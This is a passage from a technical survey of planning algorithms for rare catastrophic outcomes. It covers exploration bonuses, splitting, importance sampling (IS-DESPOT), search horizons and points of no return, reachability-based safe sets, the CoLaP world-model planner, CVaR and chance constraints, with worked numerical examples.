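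In this setting, UCB1 with c = 50 chose the better arm only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. With c = 400 it did much better. When neither arm could produce −1,000, however, c = 50 did better, and c = 400 played the worse arm too often.

The formula suggests why c = 50 fails. If the first play of the better arm gives −1,000, its bonus has to make up a difference of about 837 before UCB1 tries it again. That takes about e^280 plays with c = 50 and a few hundred with c = 400. A 10% event is a mild test, though, since it occurs 100 times as often as the fault in the fast and slow problem.

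Kim and colleagues proposed two arm-selection rules that don't depend on a single constant. Both use Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average reward, draws one value from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw.

The first rule, Adaptive UCB (A-UCB), runs two versions of UCB1, one with a constant for ordinary rewards and one with a constant for catastrophic ones. A-UCB uses Thompson sampling to select which version makes the next choice, based on the rewards each has produced so far. In a tree, A-UCB can use a large constant at nodes near a catastrophe and a small one elsewhere.

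The second rule replaces the single reward distribution with a mixture. It models ordinary and catastrophic rewards as separate groups, each with its own average, and estimates the probability of each. A large loss then changes the estimated chance of catastrophe without distorting the estimate of ordinary rewards.

Across many settings of the bandit, A-UCB beat both UCB1 and ordinary Thompson sampling in 73% of cases, and the mixture rule beat both in 78%. UCB1 with a small constant often won, usually by a small margin, when only one arm could produce −1,000, because the choice was then obvious.

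Neither rule adds evidence beyond the samples. The designer has to supply the mixture rule with a rough size for the catastrophe, and the rule's estimate of the probability depends on a starting assumption. Kim and colleagues chose an assumption that data quickly outweigh. With it, 1,000 runs of fast without a fault would give an estimated fault probability of about 1 in 100,000, and the rule would choose fast. If the starting assumption carried 100 times as much weight, the estimate would be close to 1 in 1,000 and the rule would choose slow.

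### The minefield and the aircraft

Kim and colleagues then tested the rules in tree search. In the first task, a rover crosses a 7-by-5 grid to the opposite corner, moving only up or right. About a tenth of the squares contain mines, whose positions the rover doesn't know. A mine on the rover's square explodes with a probability between 0 and 10%. An explosion carries a penalty of 10,000, compared with about 10 to 110 for an ordinary move.

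UCT with a constant of 100 remained far from the best result even with the largest budget. The other methods reached similar results with enough simulations, but A-UCB and the mixture rule needed fewer. A-UCB did better than even UCT with a constant tuned for the task, since no single constant suits every node.

The second task has five unmanned aircraft in an area about a mile across. One of them loses its GPS signal and has to choose between its planned waypoints and an emergency landing base while uncertain of its own position. It receives a reward of 100 per waypoint, with penalties of 0.5 per time step and 10,000 for coming too close to another aircraft. Kim and colleagues tested POMCP with different rules for choosing actions in the tree, running 100 random scenarios 100 times each.

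| Rule for choosing actions | Return compared with the average of all six rules | Further gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1, c = 100 | −72% | 7% |
| UCB1, c = 10,000 | +17% | 8% |
| UCB1, tuned constant | +18% | Not tested |
| Thompson sampling | −15% | 2% |
| A-UCB | +24% | 16% |
| Mixture rule | +28% | 12% |

Most of the improvement comes from avoiding a constant that is far too small. A-UCB and the mixture rule add a smaller gain over a large or tuned constant. The published results are average returns, which don't show how many near-collisions each rule prevented.

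### Splitting

The last column of the table refers to splitting, Kim and colleagues' third remedy. Splitting produces more samples of a rare event by copying the runs that come close to it. The designer defines a series of levels that lead up to the event. When a run reaches a level, the program makes several copies of it and continues each with fresh random numbers. In the aircraft task, the levels were distances of 500 and 200 feet from another aircraft, with two copies at each. The planner averaged the copies' returns before passing the result up the tree, so the extra copies didn't make near-collisions count for more than they should.

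*Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) gives the basic calculation for an event's probability. The number of starting runs is multiplied by the copying factor at each level, and the number of copies that reach the event is divided by the result. If 1,000 runs start, each survivor becomes 10 copies at each of two levels, and 50 copies reach the event, the estimate is 50/(1,000 × 10 × 10), or 0.0005.

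The gain comes from replacing one small probability with several larger ones. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) shows that, for a given number of levels, the error is smallest when each stage has the same probability. The program could split an event with a probability of 1 in a million into six stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10. With 1,000 independent runs per stage, the relative standard error would be about 23%. The same 6,000 runs without splitting would have a 99.4% chance of never reaching the event.

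Splitting works with a black-box simulator, because it only has to save states and restart from them. But the planner needs useful levels. Kim and colleagues found theirs by trying various distances and numbers of copies, and warn that the results are sensitive to both. Splitting also can't help with fast, because a single random draw decides whether the fault starts at once or never, and before that draw no run is closer to the fault than any other.

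### Importance sampling

Importance sampling handles a sudden event like this one by changing its probability in the simulations and correcting for the change afterwards. Let p(x) be the natural probability of outcome x, f(x) its contribution to the return, and q(x) the probability with which the planner draws it. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

Σ f(x) p(x) = Σ f(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x)

The left side is the expected value the planner needs. The right side is the average of f(x) under q, with each sample multiplied by the weight p(x)/q(x). The two are equal as long as q gives nonzero probability to every outcome that contributes to the sum.

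In the fast and slow problem, suppose the planner samples the fault in half of its runs. A run with the fault has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and contributes −5,920 × 0.002 = −11.84 to the loss term. A run without it contributes 0. The average is still −5.92, but the standard deviation falls from 187 to 5.92, and the standard error after 1,000 runs falls from 5.9 to 0.19. The chance of wrongly choosing fast is now less than one in a million. Plain sampling would need about a million runs for the same accuracy.

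The planner should weight only the rewards that depend on the altered draw. Fast gives a reward of 5 whether or not the fault starts, and weighting that reward too would raise the standard error from 0.19 to 0.35.

The ideal q draws each outcome in proportion to p(x) times the size of f(x). For the loss term, it draws the fault in every run, so each run contributes exactly −5.92 with no sampling error. But finding the ideal q requires already knowing the answer.

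A poor choice of q can make the estimate worse than plain sampling. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that weights can vary widely when q is a poor match for the relevant outcomes. Suppose a designer concentrates on other hazards, so the planner draws the fault only once in 10,000 runs. Each fault drawn then counts ten times as much, and the standard error after 1,000 runs rises from 5.9 to 18.7.

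The planner also has to know the ratio p/q for every draw it changes, which splitting doesn't require. If the simulator doesn't expose its probabilities, someone has to modify it enough to control the relevant random event.

### IS-DESPOT

*Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2019) added importance sampling to DESPOT, which plans over a fixed set of sampled scenarios. The resulting planner, IS-DESPOT, draws dangerous scenarios more often and multiplies each reward by the weight of the draws made up to that point.

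IS-DESPOT can learn which states to draw more often. Luo and colleagues ran ordinary DESPOT 50,000 times in simulation and recorded the return that followed each state. They grouped similar states using a few hand-picked features, such as the distance to an obstacle, and calculated the mean and variance of the returns in each group. IS-DESPOT then draws a state in proportion to

p(s) × √(mean² + variance)

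A state is therefore important if its returns are large on average, in either direction, or vary widely.

The simplest test of IS-DESPOT modifies a standard problem called Tiger. A tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.99 and behind the right door with probability 0.01. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the door without the tiger, −100 for opening the left door when the tiger is behind it, and −10,000 for making the same mistake with the right door. It can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. For the state with the tiger on the right, the formula gives a mean of −66 and a standard deviation of about 750, so IS-DESPOT draws that state 60% of the time instead of 1%.

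With 32 scenarios, IS-DESPOT was nearly optimal, while ordinary DESPOT performed worse even with 500. Bayes' rule helps explain why. If the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left, the chance that it is on the right falls to about 0.0018. Opening the right door is still a bad choice, worth about −7.8, but 41% of the time none of 500 ordinary scenarios would place the tiger there, and the door would look safe.

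The table gives the average discounted returns that Luo and colleagues reported, with one second of planning per decision. The normalized version of IS-DESPOT divides by the sum of the weights, which adds a small bias but often reduces the variance.

| Task | POMCP | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Tiger | −5.60 | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Collision avoidance | −4.19 | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
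| Demining | −17.11 | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| RockSample | 15.32 | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
| PocMan | 294 | 318 | 315 | 327 |

In the collision task, an aircraft crosses a grid and loses 1,000 if it hits a moving obstacle. In the demining task, a robot searches a 10-by-10 field where each square has a 5% chance of containing a mine, and the robot loses 1,000 if it steps on one. IS-DESPOT set off fewer mines than DESPOT. In RockSample, the Mars-rover problem, the two performed almost the same, because that task has no rare state with a large effect on the return.

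Choosing the sampling distribution by hand can be difficult even when the danger is obvious. In PocMan, Luo and colleagues tried raising the chance that a ghost chases the agent by the same amount at every distance, but the planner scored 317, no better than ordinary DESPOT. With the learned distribution, which raised the chance by different amounts at different distances, it scored 327.

They also tested the planner on a small self-driving vehicle among pedestrians, with a hand-made distribution. In one staged scene, a pedestrian who seemed to be heading for one destination abruptly turned towards another, across the vehicle's path. DESPOT had hardly sampled that possibility, so the vehicle accelerated and later needed an emergency stop. With IS-DESPOT, the vehicle kept its speed and then slowed down in time. In 15,000 simulated trials for each planner, IS-DESPOT's collision rate was nearly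 four times lower, with similar travel times. Raising the penalty for a collision did little to reduce DESPOT's collision rate. A larger penalty has no effect on a choice if none of the sampled scenarios contains the collision.

The learning method also needs examples of the rare event. With a fault probability of 1 in 1,000, 50,000 training runs of fast would contain about 50 faults. With a probability of 1 in a million, the runs would have a 95% chance of containing none, in which case IS-DESPOT would not learn to sample the fault more often. Searching the simulator separately for failures might supply examples.

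### Importance sampling and the search depth

Importance sampling doesn't make the search any deeper, and Luo and colleagues' own guarantee reflects this. Apart from constant factors, the shortfall from the best plan is at most a fraction of that plan's value plus

(Rmax · Wmax/(1 − γ)) × (sampling error + γ^D)

where D is the search depth and Wmax is a limit on the weight of any run. The sampling error shrinks as the number of scenarios grows, but γ^D does not. It comes from the rewards after the cutoff, as in the tail bound for ordinary DESPOT.

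Wmax can also grow with depth. The theorem raises the largest single-step ratio p/q to the power D, because the weights of successive draws multiply. Suppose a new fault could start at each of 100 steps with probability 0.001, and the planner sampled it with probability 0.5 instead. A run without a fault would then have a weight of 1.998^100, or about 10^30. If the planner sampled the fault with probability 0.01, the same run would have a weight of about 2.5. Small changes to the probabilities are therefore much safer than large ones when they apply at many steps.

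The product Wmax · γ^D shrinks with depth only if the largest one-step ratio is less than 1/γ, which is 1.053 at γ = 0.95. With a larger ratio, searching deeper makes the guarantee weaker. The real error may be much smaller than this bound. In the original problem, where the planner changes a single draw, the largest weight is only 1.998 at any depth, but the formula gives 1.998^D.

### Later planners

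Some newer planners extend these ideas to driving. *LEADER* (2022) learns from the planner's own experience which intentions of other road users to sample more often. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) relies on speed, searching more than 10,000 possible futures within 14 milliseconds. If these were plain independent samples, they would almost certainly include a 1-in-1,000 event but would miss a 1-in-100,000 event 90% of the time. The search also covers only the next 8 seconds.

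*Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) addresses the thinning of samples as a search tree branches. Its planner draws one set of states at each depth and uses it to evaluate all the candidate actions, so the samples don't have to be divided among branches. An importance weight accounts for how likely each action is to lead to each state. If the shared states overlap well enough with the outcomes of every action, the computation needed for a given accuracy grows polynomially with depth instead of exponentially. The planner still stops at a finite depth and uses an estimated value there. A rare outcome can also affect an action's estimated value only if it is among the shared states.

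Another approach uses the spread of observed returns to decide where to sample next. In tests on several highly random problems, the search in *Variance Driven Exploration* (2026) recommended better actions than UCT and the other methods compared. But when catastrophes are rare, the observed spread can also be wrong. In the 37% of cases where 1,000 runs of fast contain no fault, every return is 5 and the sample variance is zero, although the true standard deviation is 187. A rule that sends more simulations to actions with high observed variance would then give fast no priority.

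Researchers have made more progress estimating rare probabilities outside a planner. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to language models, using an altered copy of a model to produce rare outputs more often. For events with a probability below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the settings the researchers could check best. The method estimates how often a given model produces an event but doesn't choose between actions, so a planner would have to repeat the estimate for each action it considers.

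## Replanning and points of no return

The fast and slow problem gives the agent a single choice, but most planners choose again after every step. A 90-step search that misses a loss at step 100 will include it a few steps later, when the loss is closer. A limited search depth might therefore only delay the discovery of a distant loss, and an agent that replans could afford to be short-sighted. This is the strongest objection to the argument about search depth, and it depends on four premises:

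- The loss comes within the search depth at some later step.
- Some action available at that step still avoids the loss.
- The planner's samples at that step contain the loss.
- Avoiding the loss costs less than the planner expects to lose by staying.

### Adding an exit to fast

Suppose the agent can abandon fast for a penalty of 2, which also removes any fault. With a depth of 90, a search that starts at step t covers the rewards from step t to step t + 89, so the loss at step 100 first appears in the search at step 11. At γ = 0.95, its weight is then 0.0104. The fault is hidden, so the agent still gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the expected discounted loss from staying is about 10.4. This is larger than the penalty of 2, so the planner abandons fast.

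With this exit, fast is the right first move. An agent that collects 5 and leaves at step 11 gets a return of 5 − 2 × 0.95^11, or 3.86, compared with 0 for slow. The planner chose fast without accounting for the loss, but replanning corrected the omission in time.

Suppose the last chance to leave comes at step 5. The search at step 5 ends at step 94, so the planner has no reason to give up 2 to leave, and it stays. The search first reaches the loss six steps later, when the agent can no longer avoid it.

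| Last chance to leave | What the 90-step planner does | Its expected return | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Takes fast | −0.92 | 0 |
| Step 5 | Takes fast and stays | −0.92 | 3.45 |
| Step 11 | Takes fast and leaves at step 11 | 3.86 | 3.86 |
| Step 20 | Takes fast and leaves at step 20 | 4.28 | 4.28 |

These figures assume that the planner draws enough runs to estimate the risk accurately. In the last row, the planner waits until step 20 because later payments are discounted more heavily. An agent that misses an early exit loses 4.37, compared with 0.92 when there is no exit, because it also gives up a profitable plan.

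### How deep the search has to be

A point of no return is the last moment at which some available action still avoids a given loss. If it comes at step E and the loss at step T, a planner with search depth D finds the loss in time only if

D > T − E

With a last exit at step 5, the search depth D must be at least 96. The required depth depends on the gap between the last exit and the loss, not on how far off the loss is at the start. A 90-step search is deep enough for a loss at step 10,000 if the agent can still leave at step 9,950, but too shallow for any loss that comes 90 steps or more after the last exit. Replanning therefore works well when a robot can stop for an obstacle, but badly when an early commitment has slow consequences.

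For replanning to help, the loss must also stay at a fixed time. An agent that can postpone the loss may keep pushing it beyond the search horizon until no delaying moves remain, as when a chess program sacrifices a rook to delay losing its queen.

Replanning can improve the odds of sampling a rare fault because the planner runs new simulations at every step. If each search simulates staying 300 times, a single search has a 74% chance of missing the fault, but ten independent searches, from step 11 to step 20, have only a 5% chance of all missing it. One faulty run in 300 is enough to justify leaving, because it raises the estimated cost of staying to about 35. However, POMCP reuses its particles, so if none of them contains the fault after the first move, the later searches will miss it too. A planner that puts off leaving until the last exit also depends on what the search at that step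 happens to sample, regardless of what earlier searches found.

The penalty for leaving may also have grown too large by the time the loss enters the search. Suppose the penalty is 4 at step 0 and grows by 10% per step, while the expected loss grows by only 5.3%. The penalty is smaller than the expected loss through step 8, but larger from step 9 onward, and the gap keeps widening. When the loss enters the search at step 11, the penalty is 11.4 and the expected loss is 10.4, so staying is better under the planner's objective, even though leaving is still possible.

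### Replanning in two games

*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) tested Monte Carlo tree search on Frozen Lake, a game in which a robot crosses a slippery grid with holes it cannot climb out of. The search looked up to 30 steps ahead and replanned after every move. It won 77% of games on 1,000 random maps, while a policy computed exactly from the game's probabilities won 93%. The search ran only 40 iterations per move, so some of the gap probably comes from sampling error.

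One of their Pac-Man experiments tests the effect of short lookahead without sampling error. Before every move, the controller computed the exact probability of surviving the next 8 steps after each action, and chose an action with the highest probability. It survived for 300 steps in 70% of games. Some of the other 30% may have been unavoidable because the ghosts moved at random. Short lookahead therefore accounts for losses in at most 30% of games, but the experiment does not show the exact share.

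### Requiring a safe end state

A planner can keep its search short if it checks where each plan ends. Engineers do this in model predictive control (MPC), a form of receding-horizon planning that optimizes a short predicted motion under hard constraints. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026), a doctoral dissertation on mobile robots, explains why the check is necessary.

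Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 4 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 4²/(2 × 2), or 4 metres, to stop. At 3 metres from the wall, no command can prevent the collision. If its plans cover half a second, or about 2 metres of travel, the wall first appears in a plan when it is too late to stop. A longer horizon would help at this speed, but Derajić points out that it only postpones the problem and takes more computation.

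A terminal constraint requires every plan to end in a safe set. The set must contain no failures, and from each state in it, some allowed command must lead to another state in the set. Suppose the current plan has N steps. After the agent executes the first step, the other N − 1 remain valid, and adding a command that keeps the state in the set gives a new N-step plan that meets the constraint. The same reasoning applies after every later step, so the planner always has a safe plan available, though it may find a better one.

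For a ground robot, the simplest safe set contains every collision-free state at zero speed. This forces each plan to end almost at a standstill, which makes the robot very cautious. The largest safe set also includes every moving state from which the robot can avoid collisions forever.

In the fast and slow problem with a last exit at step 5, a terminal constraint could reject any plan that ends with fast still running and no exit left. A 90-step search, or even a 10-step one, would then choose fast and leave by step 5, for a return of 3.45. But a black-box simulator does not provide the safe set that the constraint needs. Someone has to know that running fast without an exit is dangerous, or compute it from an explicit model.

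The argument for a safe continuation also depends on the model being correct and the safe set staying the same. When a robot's sensors reveal a new obstacle, the safe set changes, and a plan that met the old constraint may violate the new one.

### Reachability values

Reachability analysis computes the largest safe set. Let c(x) be the distance to the nearest obstacle in state x, minus any required margin. The reachability value is

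V(x) = the maximum over all commands of the minimum of c over all future times

V is the smallest clearance the robot will ever have if it manoeuvres as well as possible. A negative value means that a collision is unavoidable. In the wall example, V is the robot's current distance from the wall minus its braking distance of 4 metres, so V is −1 at 3 metres and 2 at 6 metres. The formula has no discount factor, so a collision an hour away lowers V as much as one in the next second.

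The formula can include random disturbances by assuming the worst one within stated limits. This protects against rare events but ignores how rare they are. If the fault in "fast" is included as a possible disturbance, a plan that keeps "fast" running counts as unsafe whether the fault's probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

Standard solvers compute V on a grid of states, working backwards from the failures. Memory and time grow exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method is usually practical only up to about five or six variables. Derajić therefore trains neural networks on solutions computed in advance. In most of the dissertation's methods, the network predicts a correction that is never negative, and the program subtracts it from the measured distance. However wrong the network is, the result cannot mark a known obstacle as safe, but it can still mark a state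 as safe when the robot is already going too fast to stop.

Using these learned functions as terminal constraints improved collision avoidance in simulations and on real robots, with computing time similar to that of the other planners tested. The functions helped most when the planning horizon was short, as one would expect if they make up for limited lookahead.

### Horizon error and search error

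For systems with too many variables for a grid, Derajić estimates V with a tree search over extreme commands, such as full braking or maximum steering. The search looks K steps ahead and keeps only the B most promising partial manoeuvres at each step. Besides the error from dividing time into steps, the estimate can have two other errors, with opposite signs.

Horizon error makes a state look too safe, because the minimum clearance over K steps leaves out any later collision. If the robot 3 metres from the wall brakes fully for half a second, it travels 1.75 metres, so its smallest clearance in that time is 1.25 metres, although the true value is −1. The error disappears once the lookahead covers the 2 seconds the robot would need to stop. More generally, it disappears if the robot can forever maintain the clearance it has at the end of the search.

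Search error makes a state look too dangerous, because the search may discard the manoeuvre that would have avoided the collision. A larger B reduces this error. On a simulated pendulum, deeper searches needed a larger B because the search can discard the best branch at each extra step. Extending the horizon with a fixed budget can therefore replace the error from a short horizon with search error.

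Derajić measured the effect of the horizon on a simulated underwater vehicle with 12 state variables. K stayed at 40 and B at 800, while the time step varied. With steps of 0.02 seconds, the search covered 0.8 seconds, less than the vehicle needs to brake. Of the states that the resulting network classified as safe, 3.94% led to a violation in later simulations. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the search covered 2 seconds, and the figure fell to 0.63%. With steps of 0.4 seconds, the search covered 16 seconds, but the steps were too coarse, and 7.02% of the states classified as unsafe were safe in simulation.

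The two errors have opposite signs only because nothing in this model is random, so an incomplete search can miss only an escape. In the fast and slow problem, a short horizon and a small sample both make the fast option look too good, so neither error offsets the other.

### Planning on thin ice

Some planners learn a model of the world from recorded images and have neither an explicit list of hazards nor a simulator that returns random outcomes. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoLaP for such planners. CoLaP builds on LeWorldModel (LeWM), which converts each image into a list of numbers and predicts the next list after a "chunk" of five actions. LeWM's planner usually searches five chunks ahead and selects the plan whose predicted end state is closest to an image of the goal.

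In the main example, an agent can reach its goal in 10 chunks by crossing ice, or in 20 by going around it. Halfway across, the agent falls through with probability 0.5 and stays stuck until the episode ends at chunk 50. Crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 chunks on average, so the detour is better. LeWM's planner still crosses, because its training rewards predictions close to the average outcome, which resembles neither a successful crossing nor a fall.

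Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a larger search can't correct this. Their proof, which resembles the earlier argument about simulators A and B, uses two worlds in which the detour takes 20 chunks. In the safe world, crossing always takes 10. In the dangerous world, crossing traps the agent half the time and takes 30 on average. The average next state after starting to cross is the same in both worlds, so a planner that is given only this average must cross with the same probability q in each. It wastes 10(1 − q) chunks on average in the safe world and 10q in the dangerous one. These add up to 10 for any q. The two routes separate at the first move and meet again only at the goal, so replanning comes too late to switch routes.

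For a trap with probability p, a crossing time of T and an episode length of L, the general bound on the total waste is p(L − T)/2, rounded down.

### A time-to-goal that works one way

CoLaP leaves the world model unchanged and alters the planner in three ways. It samples eight futures for each plan instead of using one average prediction. It scores each future by the estimated time to reach the goal and averages the scores. It lets a plan branch, so later actions can depend on what the agent observes after one or two chunks. The agent executes two chunks and then replans.

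The time-to-goal estimate works like a reachability value at the end of the search. A neural network learns to estimate how many chunks it takes to get from any state to any other. Training pushes the estimate up for random pairs of recorded states, but holds it near or below 1 for consecutive states. Falling through the ice takes one chunk, so the estimate for falling in stays small. No recorded episode leads back out, so the estimate for getting out rises to a cap of about 50 chunks. The network thus learns which outcomes are irreversible without anyone labelling them as failures.

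The distance estimate has to differ by direction. If the estimated distance out had to equal the distance in, it would be at most one chunk, and the fallen agent would seem at most one chunk further from the goal than before it fell.

### Results on nine tasks

Chowdhury and colleagues tested CoLaP on nine simulated tasks, with 200 episodes each. In seven of them, a typical crossing of the hazard causes an irreversible failure half the time. The table gives success rates. The second column of results shows results for CoLaP's time-to-goal with a single predicted future, and the third shows the best of three policies that learn actions directly from the recordings, without planning.

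| Task | LeWM's planner | One future with time-to-goal | Best policy without planning | CoLaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice in a room | 75.0% | 77.5% | 67.0% | 99.5% |
| Cracked floor at one of two doors | 39.0% | 57.5% | 73.5% | 83.5% |
| Random pushes, nothing irreversible | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Locked door, nothing irreversible | 0% | 60.5% | 7.0% | 71.0% |
| Robot arm, thin hazard | 60.5% | 67.5% | 78.0% | 92.0% |
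| Robot arm, thicker hazard | 57.0% | 69.0% | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| Pushing a block past a pit | 37.5% | 14.5% | 42.0% | 13.5% |
| Pushing a block, pit for the pusher | 46.0% | 36.0% | 65.5% | 50.5% |
| Carrying a cube over a hole | 0% | 0% | 32.5% | 0.5% |

CoLaP averages 66.8%, against 45.4% for LeWM's planner. CoLaP does poorly on the three tasks with objects, mostly because the underlying planner fails there even without the hazard. The block and the pit also show a horizon problem, because the safe route first takes the pusher away from its goal position and a five-chunk search rarely completes the route. LeWM's planner does better there by pushing straight across despite the risk.

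Chowdhury and colleagues tested every combination of the parts to find out which ones matter. They used four tasks that a planner solves almost perfectly with a single predicted future when the hazard is switched off.

| Parts included | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| Branching | 61.2% |
| Sampled futures | 61.9% |
| Time-to-goal | 67.9% |
| Sampled futures and branching | 63.4% |
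| Time-to-goal and branching | 70.1% |
| Sampled futures and time-to-goal | 88.9% |
| All three | 91.4% |

Sampled futures add 6.5 points alone and 21 points when the time-to-goal scores them. Showing the planner a fall helps little if a fallen agent near the goal still gets a good score. With a symmetric time-to-goal, sampled futures without branching reach only 61.1%. Extra computation also helped little. On a slightly different set of four tasks, giving the single-future planner at least 20 times as many candidate plans raised its average from 59.6% to 61.8%, while CoLaP reached 81.4%.

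Branching adds little on these tasks because the fall comes without warning. Both branching and replanning help only if the agent can observe something useful before the irreversible outcome. On the locked-door task, where a switch shows which door is open, branching raised success from 59% to 87% in a test with a perfect simulator.

CoLaP's reported lead over its closest rival, the same planner without branching, is probably too large. The main comparison gives this rival 79.0% and 66.5% on the two robot-arm tasks, but the ablation study gives the same design 89.0% and 89.5%. The lower figures match the published results for 32 sampled futures instead of eight. Using the ablation figures would shrink the lead from 6.8 points to about 3.

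### What the training data must contain

CoLaP can learn that a fall is irreversible only if the recordings contain falls. In the robot-arm data, the arm broke in 15.5% and 21.6% of the episodes. The part that samples futures also needs episodes that the world model has not trained on (5,000 per task here), because the world model may have memorized the outcomes of its own training episodes. Moments just before a possible accident are rare, so Chowdhury and colleagues used the simulator's record of positions to find them and made them half of this part's training examples. This required knowing where the hazards were, though not labelling the outcomes.

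The recordings must also include recoveries. If an agent can climb out of a ditch but never does so in the data, nothing limits the network's estimate of how long it takes to get out, so the network will treat the ditch as inescapable.

Irreversible failures must also be visible to the network. In these tasks, whatever fails freezes and turns dark. If a fault looked like normal operation until step 100, the network could not distinguish the two before then.

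The time-to-goal omits risks beyond the search. It estimates the fewest chunks in which the recordings connect two states, so it treats a lucky crossing as the normal case. If the ice lies more than five chunks ahead, the planner doesn't account for the danger until the ice comes within its search, and then avoids it only if the detour is still open.

CoLaP's tests do not cover rare catastrophes, since the lowest failure probability for a typical crossing was 25%. If that probability were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 99.2% chance that none of the eight sampled futures included a fall. The objective would also favour crossing the ice, because it never scores a failure as worse than a wasted episode. Crossing would take an average of 10.04 chunks, compared with 20 for the detour, so even a perfect version of the planner would cross.

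## Risk measures and limits on failure probability

A planner that maximizes the expected return will accept some chance of ruin if the gain is large enough. In the fast and slow problem, it chooses fast when the loss is 100,000, which discounting reduces to 592. A designer who objects can change how the planner compares possible returns while keeping the rewards and the discount factor. The planner can evaluate each action by its worst cases, or reject any plan whose probability of failure is above a limit.

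### Averaging the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return within the worst fixed share of cases. With a share α of 100% it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst possible return. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give a formula that also works when a single outcome straddles the boundary of the worst share:

CVaR_α(Z) = the maximum over ν of ν − (1/α) · E[max(ν − Z, 0)]

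Here Z is the return and ν is a candidate for the boundary. For fast, the worst 1% of runs consists of the 0.1% with the fault, which return −587, and another 0.9% that return 5. The CVaR is therefore 0.1 × (−587) + 0.9 × 5, or about −54. Slow has a CVaR of 0, so the planner now chooses slow, although fast has the higher expected value.

As long as the fault is rarer than α, CVaR in effect multiplies its probability by 1/α. With α at 1%, that lowers the break-even loss at step 100 from about 844,500 to 8,445. With α above about 12%, the planner chooses fast again. Discounting still applies. If the loss of 100,000 came at step 200, its discounted size would be 3.5, the CVaR of fast would be 4.65, and the planner would choose fast.

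Value at risk, an older measure, is the return at the boundary of the worst share of outcomes. For fast at 1%, it is 5 however large the loss, because the fault is too rare to reach the boundary. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) shows that an arbitrarily small probability of a sufficiently extreme loss can change CVaR by any amount, while value at risk barely changes. This sensitivity is the reason to use CVaR when catastrophes are the concern, though statisticians may consider it a flaw because one bad data point can dominate the estimate.

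However, CVaR estimated from simulations reflects only the outcomes that occur in them. If every simulation stops at step 90, every run of fast returns 5, so the average of the worst 1% is also 5. The result is the same if the simulations are long enough but none of them contains the fault.

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) builds CVaR into tree search and offers a second version for samples that understate the risk. The second version considers every distribution within a set distance of the sampled one, where distance is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Suppose 1,000 runs of fast all return 5. The true distribution is 0.59 away from the sampled one, so a radius of 0.6 includes it, and the lowest CVaR within that radius is about −55. But with the same radius, the lowest CVaR for slow is −60, so the planner still chooses fast.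 The method would help here only if the planner had a reason to use a larger radius for fast than for slow.

### Limiting the probability of failure

A chance constraint keeps the average return as the objective but restricts the plans. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, define it for POMDPs. The designer lists the failures, which are combinations of state and action that should not occur, and sets a limit Δ. The planner then looks for the plan with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

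P(at least one failure during the whole run) ≤ Δ

With Δ = 0.0005, the constraint rules out fast whether the loss is 100,000 or 100 billion, and whether it comes at step 100 or step 10,000. With Δ = 0.01, the constraint permits fast, and the planner goes back to comparing averages. The size of the loss has no effect on the constraint, whereas CVaR depends on both size and probability. If the simulation stopped at step 90, the estimated failure probability of fast would be zero, which satisfies any limit.

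The total risk of failure also grows with the length of the task. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per step adds up to about 1% over 100 steps, and in a task that never ends the total eventually exceeds any limit below 100%.

Some similar constraints are weaker. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes chance constraints from constraints on an expected cost. Limiting the expected discounted loss to at most 1 would permit fast, whose expected loss is 0.59. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) limits the probability that a discounted sum of costs exceeds a budget. At γ = 0.95, a failure with a cost of 1 at step 100 adds only 0.006 to that sum, so a budget of 0.01 would let the agent cause this failure in every run.

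### Plans that the agent later abandons

A plan that maximizes expected return at the start still maximizes it at each later step, given what has happened so far. This property is called time consistency, and CVaR of the whole return lacks it. Gagne and Dayan show this with two choices. The first move gives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice, between a safe option that gives 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

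Suppose the agent uses CVaR at the worst 10%. At the start, the cases that reach the second choice are exactly the worst 10%, so CVaR averages over all their outcomes. That average is 0 for the safe option and 0.7 for the gamble, so the agent plans to gamble. If it reaches the second choice and recalculates, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes are now losses of 2, so the gamble scores −2 and the agent takes the safe option. A planner that replans at every step with the same α will therefore sometimes choose its first action based on a later action that it won't take.

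One remedy is to adjust α based on the agent's luck so far. An agent that reached the second choice would raise α from 10% to 100% and gamble as planned. The best action then depends on the agent's history as well as its current state, which makes such policies hard to compute. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) examines why one established method for computing them can miss the best policy.

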